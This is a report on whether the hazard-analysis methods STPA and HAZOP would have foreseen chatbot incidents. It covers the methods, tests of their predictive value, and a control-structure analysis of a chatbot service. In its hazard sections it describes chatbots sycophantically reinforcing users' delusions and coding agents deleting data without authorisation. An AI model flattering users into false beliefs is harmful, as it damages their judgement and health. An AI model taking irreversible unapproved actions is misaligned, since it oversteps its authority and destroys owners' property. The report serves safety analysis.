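# STPA and HAZOP applied in retrospect to chatbot deployment incidents

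## The two methods and the question asked of them

Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and HAZOP (Hazard and Operability study) to work out, before an accident, how a system could kill someone or destroy something people value. HAZOP originated in the British chemical industry in the 1960s, and the process industries still rely on it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues developed STPA several decades later, and most of its users so far work in aviation, defence and car-making. Neither method was designed for chatbots. The question is whether a team that had used one of them before release would have identified the harms discovered after people began using chatbots and AI agents.

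This report covers three kinds of harm. In delusion reinforcement, a chatbot agrees with a user's false beliefs and elaborates on them, sometimes over a very long exchange, while the user drifts further from reality. In emotional dependence, a user relies on a chatbot for comfort and company so heavily that the rest of their life suffers. In data loss, a coding agent, which is a program built on a language model that writes code and runs it on the user's machines, deletes files or a database that the user needed. Nobody appears to have published a full STPA or HAZOP of such incidents, so the worked analyses in later sections are reconstructions from the public record, made with the outcome already known.

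### Losses, hazards and a train door

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for STPA, define a *loss* as anything that the stakeholders in a system find unacceptable, such as death, injury, property damage, a failed mission or leaked information. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas harmlessly away.

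Two restrictions keep the list of hazards short. The designers must have some control over the state, so the release counts as a hazard but the wind does not. It must also be a state that nobody ever wants. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are built to fly. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an analyst with more than about seven to ten hazards should start merging them. *Hazard analysis* is the structured search for the ways in which a system could reach one of these states. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier tutorial by Leveson and Thomas, describes it as "investigating an accident before it happens".

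The *Primer* uses the doors of a subway train as its example. The loss is an injured passenger. The hazards are that the doors close on someone in the doorway, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. Inverting each hazard gives a *safety constraint*, such as that the doors must never open while the train is moving. Even in this simple example, preventing one hazard can cause another. Keeping the doors shut is the surest way to stop people from falling out, but it can trap and kill them in a fire.

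### STAMP, the theory under STPA

Every method of hazard analysis is based on an idea of why accidents happen. The traditional idea is that they result from a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments hit a worker. On this view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts more reliable and putting barriers between events.

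Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nothing enforces the constraints on how the system behaves. A broken part can cause this, but so can incomplete software requirements, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's landing legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but the software requirements left it out. The software met its requirements, but it treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

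STAMP describes control as a loop. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues *control actions* to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a *process model*, which represents the state of the process. In a person this is a mental model; in software it may be a few stored values. Many accidents start when the model doesn't match the real state. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, so a regulator, an insurer or a manager who sets priorities can also appear in the diagram. They warn that an arrow from controller to process does not mean the process will always obey. Pilots, for example, can and sometimes should disregard air traffic control.

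### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first defines the losses, hazards and constraints, as above for the train, and then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. In the train example, a door controller can send four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing) to the mechanism that moves the doors, and sensors send feedback to the controller. The analysis is the same whether the controller is a human or a computer. From the hazards, the analyst can work out that the controller's process model must include whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether someone is in the doorway. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller that issues a command without the feedback it would need to choose the command safely.

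In the third step, the analyst looks for the circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. Whether "open the doors" is safe depends on when the command is given, so an *unsafe control action* always includes its context. That context must be the true state of the world, regardless of what the controller's process model contains. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the "open doors" command, following the *Primer*.

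| How the command is unsafe | Example for "open doors" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The train is at a platform and someone is caught in the doorway; or the train has stopped and there is an emergency |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The train is moving; or it has stopped out of line with the platform and there is no emergency |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The train stops in an emergency and the command comes more than a set number of seconds later |
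| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because "stop opening" is a separate command with its own analysis |

The fourth type applies to continuous actions such as braking. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes can come on correctly at landing but release before the aircraft has slowed enough.

Thomas added a systematic way to fill in such a table. The analyst lists the variables in the process model and goes through every combination of their values. Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts for the question "is it hazardous to withhold the open command here?" These reduce to six rows, because once the train is moving the other three variables make no difference to the answer. Doing the same for giving the command reveals a conflict when there is a fire on a moving train. Opening the doors risks throwing people onto the track, but keeping them shut traps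 people with the smoke. No rule for the door controller can resolve this, so the *Primer* suggests changing the rest of the train instead, with a way through to the next car and brakes that apply automatically.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This is believable, since a command is either given or withheld, and anything else concerns its timing, duration or size. But the *Primer* acknowledges that the systematic method finds every unsafe control action only for the conditions the analyst has included. If nobody lists "someone is in the doorway" as a variable, the team will miss the matching unsafe control action, however carefully they fill in the remaining rows.

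The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas divide the causes into four classes, two for unsafe control actions and two for safe ones that fail to take effect. The door examples here are modeled on their aircraft examples.

- The controller's own behaviour produces the unsafe command. A programmer wrote the rule as "open when speed is zero" and left out the check for a platform.
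- Feedback misleads the controller. The wheels lock and slide on a wet rail, so the speed sensors read zero while the train is still moving.
- The control path loses a good command. In an emergency the controller sends "open", but the door motor has no power.
- The controlled process does not respond. The motor pushes, but the door has jammed in its frame.

The second of these yields a concrete requirement, that the controller must not infer a standstill from wheel speed alone. The purpose of the analysis is to produce such requirements. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes such as "sensor failure" without describing the scenario around them, because a list hides how several harmless-looking facts combine. The *Primer* adds that analysts sometimes stop after the third step. It offers much less guidance for the fourth, which depends most on their experience.

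### HAZOP

HAZOP has a more practical origin. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, traces it to the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division of ICI, then a large British chemical company. In the 1960s the division was building much bigger plants than before and having trouble with them. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. In 1964 engineers there tried applying method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the full procedure on a boiler plant, and in 1977 the industry's trade association published the first guide. There is now an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

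*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes HAZOP as starting with a drawing or other representation of the design. The team divides the system into sections called *nodes*, such as a length of pipe, a tank or one stage of a reaction. For each node it states the *design intent*, meaning what that part is supposed to do. It then combines a *guide word* with a parameter such as flow, pressure or temperature to produce a deviation. For example, "more" and "flow" give "increased flow". For every deviation that makes sense, the team records its possible consequences, its possible causes and the existing safeguards on a worksheet, and recommends a change where the safeguards look inadequate.

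This sketch applies HAZOP to the train doors in the *Primer*, which does not do so itself. The assumed design intent is that, when the train has stopped at a platform, the platform-side doors open fully and stay open until boarding ends. The meanings of the first six guide words follow the list that Primatech, a consultancy, gives its clients.

| Guide word | Meaning | Deviation for the doors |
|---|---|---|
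| NO | None of the intention happens | The doors stay shut |
| MORE | More of it than intended | The doors stay open after boarding ends |
| LESS | Less of it than intended | The doors open halfway |
| AS WELL AS | The intention happens and so does something else | The doors on the track side open too |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | Some doors open and others do not |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | The doors close on people who are boarding |
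| OTHER THAN | Something different happens instead | The doors open where there is no platform |

A worksheet entry for the last row might list a faulty position sensor as the cause, a passenger falling onto the track as the consequence, and the driver's view of the platform as the existing safeguard. The team would probably decide that a glance from the driver is not enough and ask for a second sensor.

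The quality of a HAZOP depends heavily on the people doing it. Crawley describes a slack period in the 1980s when untrained chairmen rattled off guide words and teams worked through combinations that were meaningless for the plant they were studying. He and others later wrote guidance that called for choosing the sensible combinations beforehand, after reading about past accidents. He also insists that the study leader must not supply the answers, even when they recognise a scenario from an earlier job, because doing so would discourage the team.

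Pressure and flow mean little in a computer program, so software engineers have adapted HAZOP's vocabulary. Teikari describes a version by Lawrence that replaces physical parameters with qualities such as accuracy and robustness, and single guide words with short phrases. One phrase is "Function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied", which for a train door would be a command to open while the train is moving. Engineers on a South Korean project applied a similar scheme to the software of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system.

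### Two ideas of what goes wrong

For the doors, the two methods produce nearly the same list, but they rest on different assumptions. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the design intent, so it treats that intent as the standard. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas class HAZOP with the event-chain methods, although it works with deviations and the others work with failures. They argue that an analyst cannot assume the specified functions are safe.

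If a train's specification says only "open the doors when the train has stopped", the doors will open when the train halts at a red signal in a tunnel, and nothing will have deviated from the intent as written. An STPA analyst would reach this case early, having started from the hazard of doors opening away from a station.

A HAZOP practitioner could fairly reply that the team wrote the intent badly. If it had recorded the purpose of the doors, to let people on and off at platforms, the guideword OTHER THAN would have led it to the tunnel. HAZOP can also fault the plan it starts from. Crawley reports a study of a written operating procedure which concluded that the procedure itself was dangerous. But HAZOP can catch a bad intention only if the team states the purpose behind it, and the method does less than STPA to make the team do so. The strongest claims for STPA's superiority come from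 the people who invented it, but one of them, Leveson, calls HAZOP "very powerful" in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) and writes that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

The methods also differ in how early they can be used. A HAZOP needs "a rather complete design", according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005), whereas an STPA can begin from a rough concept with one controller, one command and one process. This difference matters little for a chatbot already on the market, but it would have mattered to a developer still deciding whether the product should remember past conversations.

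### Explaining an accident and foreseeing one

STAMP has a separate tool, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), for accidents that have already happened. The investigator starts from a known loss, draws the control structure that was in place, and asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time.

Leveson's example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet, as its designers had intended, to keep liquid out of the flare. Pressure rose until the reactor burst. The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, which an ordinary report might put down to human error. According to the CAST analysis, they did so because nobody had trained them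 for start-up or shown them how fast the temperature was climbing, and because everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

A CAST investigator starts out knowing that the reaction took place. Someone doing an STPA of the same plant a year earlier would have had to list "the catalyst reacts with the warming fluid" as a context worth considering, at a site where everyone thought it impossible. That is much harder, and the question for chatbots is whether a team could have identified the danger in advance in the same way. CAST is used to show that the control structure around a chatbot explains a user's delusion. To show that an STPA would have found the danger, an analyst has to include only the losses, variables and contexts that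 a competent team would have listed without knowing the outcome.

Using a method to explain an accident is easy to confuse with asking whether the method would have predicted it, partly because investigators do use these forward-looking methods after the event. The *Primer* recommends using STPA in an investigation to generate possible scenarios, which the investigators then check against what happened. Crawley describes a similar use of HAZOP after one of two linked water tanks collapsed on an offshore platform. The investigators had rejected several explanations before they ran a HAZOP on the drawings, and one guide word led a team member to consider the slope of the vent pipe. Water could collect at the bottom of the pipe and seal it, so that emptying the tank would create a vacuum and make it collapse. The HAZOP had led to an explanation, but Crawley thinks it would "probably not" have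 identified the problem beforehand.

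## How to test a hazard analysis after the event

Crawley's doubt about the water tank applies to any hazard analysis done after an accident. The claim that "STPA would have found this" is weak evidence until the reader knows how easily the analysis could have failed.

### Why a match is easy to get

People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a hazard analysis, it mostly affects which contexts the analyst thinks of. Someone who has read about a user spending weeks in one conversation with a chatbot will include conversation length in the process model and feel that any sensible team would have done the same. They may be right, but even an honest and careful analyst can no longer tell.

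A hazard can also be worded so broadly that it covers every accident. "The chatbot damages a user's health" covers delusions, emotional dependence and wrong doses of medicine. STPA can lead to this kind of wording because Leveson and Thomas want a short list of hazards. Broad hazards are sensible in design work, where later steps add the detail, but in a test they make the accident almost certain to fit one of them.

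A longer hazard analysis is more likely to contain an entry that seems to match the accident. Suppose a sympathetic reader has a probability *p* of accepting any single entry as a match, and the analysis has *n* entries. If the entries were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a list of 20 entries would produce a match 18% of the time, and a list of 300 would produce one 95% of the time. Real entries overlap, so these figures are only illustrative.

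Some real lists are much longer than 300 entries. In a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearing transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute recalls looking at thousand-page failure modes and effects analyses (FMEAs) and thinking "where are the good parts". An FMEA describes what would happen if each part of a system failed. A safety engineer could point to such a document after almost any accident and say that the warning was there.

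### Three ways to make the test harder

The best safeguard is to use an analyst who does not know the outcome. A second person chooses the accident and gives the analyst the design documents as they stood before it, and the analyst works to a fixed time limit. Ideally the second person also includes documents for some systems that never had an accident, because an analyst who knows that something went wrong will look harder than a design team would.

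A blind test is difficult to arrange for chatbots, since most people qualified to do the work have heard of the incidents. The next best test uses only documents that date from before the first incident. A tester can examine hazard analyses published before then, as a later section does for language models. A tester who has to reconstruct the analysis can limit its inputs to what the developer could have taken from its own documents or from the literature of the time. This limit prevents the worst abuses, but it does not remove hindsight bias, because the analyst still chooses which of many old papers to consult.

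The tester should also count false alarms, because an analysis can raise its *recall*, the share of actual incidents it includes, simply by listing more scenarios. *Precision* is the share of entries that describe a real problem. It is harder to measure because a scenario that has not happened may still be real, or may not have happened only because someone prevented it. A workable rule is to count an entry as a false alarm if engineers inspect the design and conclude that the scenario cannot occur or that an existing safeguard stops it.

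STPA and HAZOP both include routine prompts, such as asking what happens in each control loop if the feedback is wrong. If one of these prompts leads to the accident, a team that did not know the outcome would probably have identified it too. Hindsight is a more likely explanation for the match if the analyst first had to add an unusual variable.

### Four levels of match, and Google's quota tool

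An analysis can anticipate an accident closely or only vaguely, so each match needs a grade on a four-level scale. A failure at Google shows how the levels differ. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes the failure from inside the company's site reliability engineering (SRE) group, which keeps its services running.

Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program called the "rightsizer" lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below the service's actual usage. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could stop a mistaken cut, but the system sent no notice that a cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

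| Level | What the analysis contains | Example for the quota tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hazard | A service has fewer resources than it needs |
| 2 | The unsafe control action in its context | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service is using |
| 3 | The causal scenario | The usage figure is too low, the rightsizer acts on it, and nobody hears of the cut while it is pending |
| 4 | A requirement that would have blocked the accident | No cut takes effect until the service's owners have received notice and confirmed the usage figure |

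The requirement in the last row is a reconstruction, not Google's wording. The scale also works for a HAZOP if a deviation replaces the unsafe control action and the team's recommended safeguard replaces the requirement.

Level 4 needs the most care, because many requirements look adequate and are not. A requirement reaches level 4 only if it still works when the controller's process model is wrong. Falzone and Treynor Sloss invert the unsafe control action in the usual way to get the rule that the rightsizer must not cut a quota below what the service currently requires. Programmers could have implemented that rule perfectly and the outage would still have happened, because the program would have checked the new quota against the same wrong figure. The delay is an even better example, because its designers had this kind of accident in mind and it still failed for lack of a message to a human.

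Falzone and Treynor Sloss published their analysis three years after the outage, so it does not show that STPA would have predicted it. The way they reached the scenario is still fairly persuasive. Google's engineers had put much more effort into the algorithm that sets quotas than into measuring usage, which involved several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic. Analysts using STPA routinely examine the feedback path of every control loop, so a team working through the rightsizer in 2020 would have had to ask what happens if the usage figure is too low. It is less certain that the team would have found the missing notice, since they would have had to treat the people who could cancel a cut as controllers who need feedback of their own.

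Google also piloted STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises the pilot from a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified defects whose discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. That is impressive for less than ten engineer-months of work, but the analysis came after the incidents, so the engineers may well have known what had gone wrong. To judge the result properly, we would need to know how many defects they listed in total and how many major incidents in the same period the list did not cover.

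In later claims about forward-looking use, Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google's teams have since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems and fixed them before they led to an outage, with each analysis taking weeks of engineers' time. Nobody can check how many of those scenarios would have caused an outage, but busy engineers judged them worth fixing, which is some evidence that the lists were not mostly false alarms.

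### A blind test on a reactor's emergency pump

EPRI came closer to a proper test. Its members, mostly power companies, had complained that the usual methods worked poorly on digital control systems. EPRI therefore analyzed two real events from nuclear plants using six methods, including two kinds of FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

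The first event involved a pump that forces cooling water into a reactor under high pressure. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a digital controller regulates the steam by adjusting a governor valve. During a routine test, the operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself off. They tried two or three times with the same result.

Bruce Geddes, who worked on the study, explained the cause to the regulator's advisory committee. A steam valve upstream was shut but leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute before the operators pressed start. The governor valve was open because the software would reset it only after the turbine had slowed almost to a stop. When the operators pressed start, the upstream valve began to open. A switch on that valve sent the controller an "enable" signal once the valve was 17% open. To protect the turbine, the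 software closed the governor valve if the speed passed 1,000 revolutions per minute before that signal arrived. A turbine starting from rest could never reach that speed in time, but this one did because it was already turning. The operators could not see any of this because their panel showed water flow but not turbine speed.

Apart from the leak, everything worked as its designers had intended. Geddes gave a block diagram of the system to two researchers at MIT, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, without telling them what had happened. Three days later they sent back a list of things that could make the system misbehave. The list included the delayed signal from the valve switch, which the plant had named as the root cause. The plant's remedy was to bypass the switch so that the enable signal arrived at once.

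This is a level 3 match by analysts who did not know the cause. It is the best single piece of evidence that analysts can use STPA to foresee an accident, but there are several reasons not to overstate it.

- Thomas knew that there was an accident to find.
- He is also one of the people who developed the method, and a utility's own engineers would have had much less practice.
- The list was longer than the one cause, and EPRI told the researchers to stop once it saw the right answer, so there is no count of false alarms.
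- It is unclear whether the list also connected the delay with the leaking valve that made it dangerous.

The comparison was also not really blind, because EPRI's team had chosen the event and knew its cause. Thomas nevertheless describes it as a blind study of multiple methods in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*. Geddes said that a parts-based FMEA or a fault tree would not have shown the problem. He may be right, but this is his judgement and not the result of a blind trial.

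Thomas's ignorance of the plant seems to have helped him. An STPA table for one of the commands had five variables with 108 combinations of values, which Thomas could merge into about seven rows. Geddes objected that one combination, a turbine running too slowly while the flow of water was too high, could not happen. Thomas told him that shafts break and valves leak, and that Geddes's assumptions were not always valid. Assumptions of this kind also misled the staff at Moerdijk.

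The committee was less impressed than Geddes. One member, John Stetkar, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table". He said a person still has to decide whether each row is hazardous, and will lose interest long before the end of a big table. He pointed out that this was a simple system, and that diesel generator designers had learned fifty years earlier to bypass protective functions of this kind in an emergency. Thomas replied that the table is only half of STPA, and that its purpose is to help experienced engineers avoid missing anything.

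Stetkar's remark about diesels may itself reflect hindsight bias, since he had just heard the answer. Neither the designers of the turbine controller nor the operators who kept pressing the button had seen the problem. But he had found a real weakness in the test. If the flaw was familiar to diesel engineers, one of them might have spotted it on the block diagram without any method. EPRI described no control group of engineers working that way, so the result does not separate STPA's contribution from that of two very able analysts.

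HAZOP succeeded on the second event, but the test was not blind, because EPRI's engineers already knew the cause and were trying to see whether another method would lead to it. A module that carried data between parts of a plant's cooling-water controls had failed. Technicians removing it dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board that connected the modules and disabled a second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half, pumps stopped, and the plant shut down. The engineers had left a failure of that board out of their FMEA, although some had been doing FMEAs for thirty years. They found it when a facilitator from Rolls-Royce led them through a HAZOP, starting from the deviation "no signal".

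Dave Blanchard, another member of the EPRI team, told the committee that no single method clearly offered both completeness and a reasonable amount of work. He suggested using fault trees to find the equipment that matters most to the plant, then STPA to examine the digital system that controls it. Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, report the same conclusion from EPRI's research and describe the combined method that followed. On a small cooling rig in their laboratory, adding unsafe control actions to a fault tree raised the number of basic events from seven to 30. The enlarged tree gave 176 combinations that could drain the tank, only 12 of which consisted entirely of ordinary hardware failures. EPRI has since become more confident in STPA. Gibson's EPRI slides, *Risk Informed Design* (2022), call it "an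 efficient and proven method", and EPRI's procedure uses it to identify hazards and their causes.

STPA's inventors, Leveson and Thomas, write in their handbook that analysts have compared it with HAZOP and other older methods many times, and that STPA found every scenario the others did and many more. They also say that in some cases where the analysts had not been told of an accident, only STPA found its cause. If that held across many independent trials, it would be strong evidence. But they support it with a footnote citing presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA. The EPRI test fits their description of these cases, but one of the inventors was an analyst in it.

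### Experiments that count findings

Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA takes much less time than the traditional methods, but a controlled experiment suggests otherwise. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, applying each method to a different system (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The experiment did not include HAZOP. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task, and most had little experience of safety analysis.

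| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage of requirement types | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

The students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA and produced 36% more safety requirements. Both differences were statistically significant. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to use or understand did not differ significantly.

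Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, however, calculated "recall" by dividing the number of requirements found with one method by the total found with all three, so the measure does not involve any accident. The three figures add up to exactly 1, so either the methods never produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total counts duplicates. In either case, the figure measures each method's share of everything the students wrote down. STPA produced longer lists by this measure, and more varied ones according to the coverage figure, but neither figure measures whether the additional entries were correct. The numbers also come from only nine group reports, three for each method.

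Research on what HAZOP teams overlook has a similar limitation. MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares HAZOPs at three oil and gas sites with Process Flow Failure Modes, a method he promotes. Before the team meets, an analyst follows the flow through the plant's drawings and lists the ways each component could fail. The HAZOP teams listed 822 causes of trouble, and MacGregor's method produced 1,682. He took some care over the design. The HAZOPs had different teams and different experienced facilitators, and he did not look at their worksheets while preparing his own lists.

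MacGregor gives several explanations for the gap. Two of the three HAZOP teams never considered a fire. Some assumed they had covered a power cut by looking at each pump failing separately, although a power cut can stop several pumps at once. Others trusted that every valve was in the position shown on the drawing. At one site, the team listed fewer and fewer causes relative to the other method as the meeting went on, and MacGregor suspects they were tired or short of time.

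But finding more causes did not improve safety proportionately. At the largest site, a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products, the rival method found more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but produced only about a third more recommendations. The plant had already acted on some of the HAZOP's advice, which may explain part of the difference. MacGregor guesses that one in ten of the missed causes could release something dangerous, and that one in ten of those lacks adequate safeguards. On his figures, about nine of the 860 additional causes would matter. Even nine is too many in a refinery, but the raw count is a poor measure of precision.

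The HAZOP teams also found things that his method had missed. The five at the first site all concerned where equipment was located or how staff ran and maintained it. Only people who worked there could have known about them, so reading the drawings more systematically would not have helped.

MacGregor cites a review of 21 major incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent contributing factor was that the earlier hazard review had failed to identify a credible cause. This shows that hazard reviews miss causes of real accidents, but not how often. The board investigates plants where something went wrong, so the sample leaves out plants where the hazard review worked. Its investigators also knew the outcome when they decided which causes had been credible.

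A better design would follow one analysis forward and compare it with what then happens. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981), from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice while a chemical plant was being built and then operated. Taylor argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. That distinction affects how to score a miss. If a chatbot developer states that its analysis leaves out users' mental health, a reviewer can see the gap and ask someone to fill it. If the analysis covers mental health but has no entry for a chatbot agreeing with a delusion, the team considered the right area and missed the hazard.

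## A chatbot service drawn as a control structure

This analysis covers a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, as OpenAI ran it in the spring of 2025, and coding agents built on similar models. The system includes the company, the app, the language model and the user. The analysis excludes fraud and other deliberate misuse. Later studies can be used to test the diagram but not to draw it, because a team working that spring would not have had them.

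### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For a chatbot, three losses matter here:

- L1: loss of life or damage to health
- L2: damage to the user's judgement or relationships
- L3: loss of data or property

L1 and L3 would appear on almost any engineer's list. L2 is the entry most likely to have been added in hindsight, so it needs a source from the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that May, reports that staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth, and that research on emotional reliance was under way. Neither was part of the tests a new version had to pass before release, but a team inside OpenAI could have listed L2 from what its colleagues already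 knew. The team might still have ranked it low. OpenAI concedes that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen much less of this use a year earlier.

Three hazards lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas describe constraints that invert a hazard and constraints for when prevention fails, such as that someone or something must detect when two aircraft come too close and act. The last column applies constraints of this second kind to the chatbot.

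| Hazard | Leads to | If it happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The service sustains or strengthens a dangerous false belief | L1, L2 | Detect this and stop reinforcing the belief |
| H2: The user relies on the service in place of people or care | L1, L2 | Detect this and help the user back towards people or care |
| H3: Data changes irreversibly without an authorised decision | L3 | Stop further changes and tell the owner at once |

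Leveson and Thomas warn against putting "unsafe" in a hazard because it makes the definition circular, and "dangerous" in H1 comes close to that. Here a belief is dangerous if acting on it could foreseeably injure someone, lead the user to abandon treatment, or cut the user off from the people around them. Most beliefs about faked moon landings do not meet this definition. In H3, a decision is authorised if someone entitled to make it has approved that particular change, so telling an agent to tidy up a project does not authorise it to delete the customer database.

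H2 is harder to define. The test here is whether the service displaces contact or care the user would otherwise have had or sought. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night and still sees friends is not in the hazardous state. Someone who is housebound, with no friends or therapist, has nothing for the chatbot to replace, and many people would call the service a benefit. Another analyst could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

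### How PHASE adapts STPA to AI

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where people agree about what counts as unsafe. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, describes the changes the method needed, and presents the resulting guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

- A linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies and alerts a doctor, who makes the decision.
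- A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each one. Researchers in Canada are developing it.
- Text-to-image platforms turn written prompts into pictures, which artists use as storyboards for videos.

The cases differ in how much the analysts knew. For the insulin system, Rismani met the researchers monthly for eight months. For the image platforms, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with the project's developers.

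The first change was to the losses. The list for the image platforms contains no deaths or injuries, but it includes loss of creativity and loss of diversity. Rismani and colleagues ended up with three categories: safety-critical losses, performance losses, and "sociotechnical" losses, meaning harms to people or groups that fit neither of the others. L2 is a sociotechnical loss. Rismani and colleagues also moved the system boundary. Developers choose the data and the design but cannot directly control what a model learns, so the analysts drew boundaries around the processes of building and using a system rather than around the model. For the image platforms, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to producing and publishing one particular output. A chatbot has the same problem, which is why this analysis covers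 three hazards and not everything that people do with ChatGPT.

The control diagram also had to allow components to change roles. The sepsis model normally advises the doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow its alerts, the model constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. STPA already allows one component to be both controller and controlled, as when an aircraft's automation takes commands from the crew and sends commands to the brakes. PHASE adds that the order of the hierarchy can change with an organisation's policy or people's habits.

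Rismani and colleagues had to modify the search for unsafe control actions only a little. They found malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin; poor design choices, such as a badly set safety filter; and failures of coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. Whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on its timing. They also added a type of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than its safeguards change. OpenAI's description of users turning to ChatGPT for personal advice fits this type closely.

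PHASE shows that analysts can carry out an STPA of an AI system, but not that they would have predicted an accident. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, and tried the guideline with students in a graduate course, but they did not compare their lists with later incidents. None of the three systems holds a conversation or acts as an agent. The researchers also acknowledge that describing every interaction as control and feedback captures social influence poorly, and H1 and H2 consist largely of social influence.

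### From regulator to user

The table lists the controllers from the top of the diagram to the bottom. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer, which trains the model, and the operator, which runs the product. With coding agents, the developer and operator are often different companies, and the files and databases that the agent can change are an additional process at the bottom.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
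|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Laws, fines, orders | Complaints, lawsuits, company reports | What kind of product this is and whom it could hurt |
| Developer | Trains and releases models, sets rules for their behaviour | Evaluations, expert testing, user ratings | Which replies are good for users |
| Operator | Writes standing instructions for the model, chooses features and limits | Usage figures, trials of new versions, complaints | Whether the product serves its customers |
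| Product interface | Adds saved memories to the conversation, sends notifications, ends or extends sessions | Typed text, session length, clicks | Stored settings and memories |
| Model | Replies, and runs commands if it has tools | The user's messages, the output of commands | The text of the conversation so far |
| User | Gives instructions, approves actions, rates replies, stops | Replies and whatever the app displays | What the chatbot is and how far to trust it |

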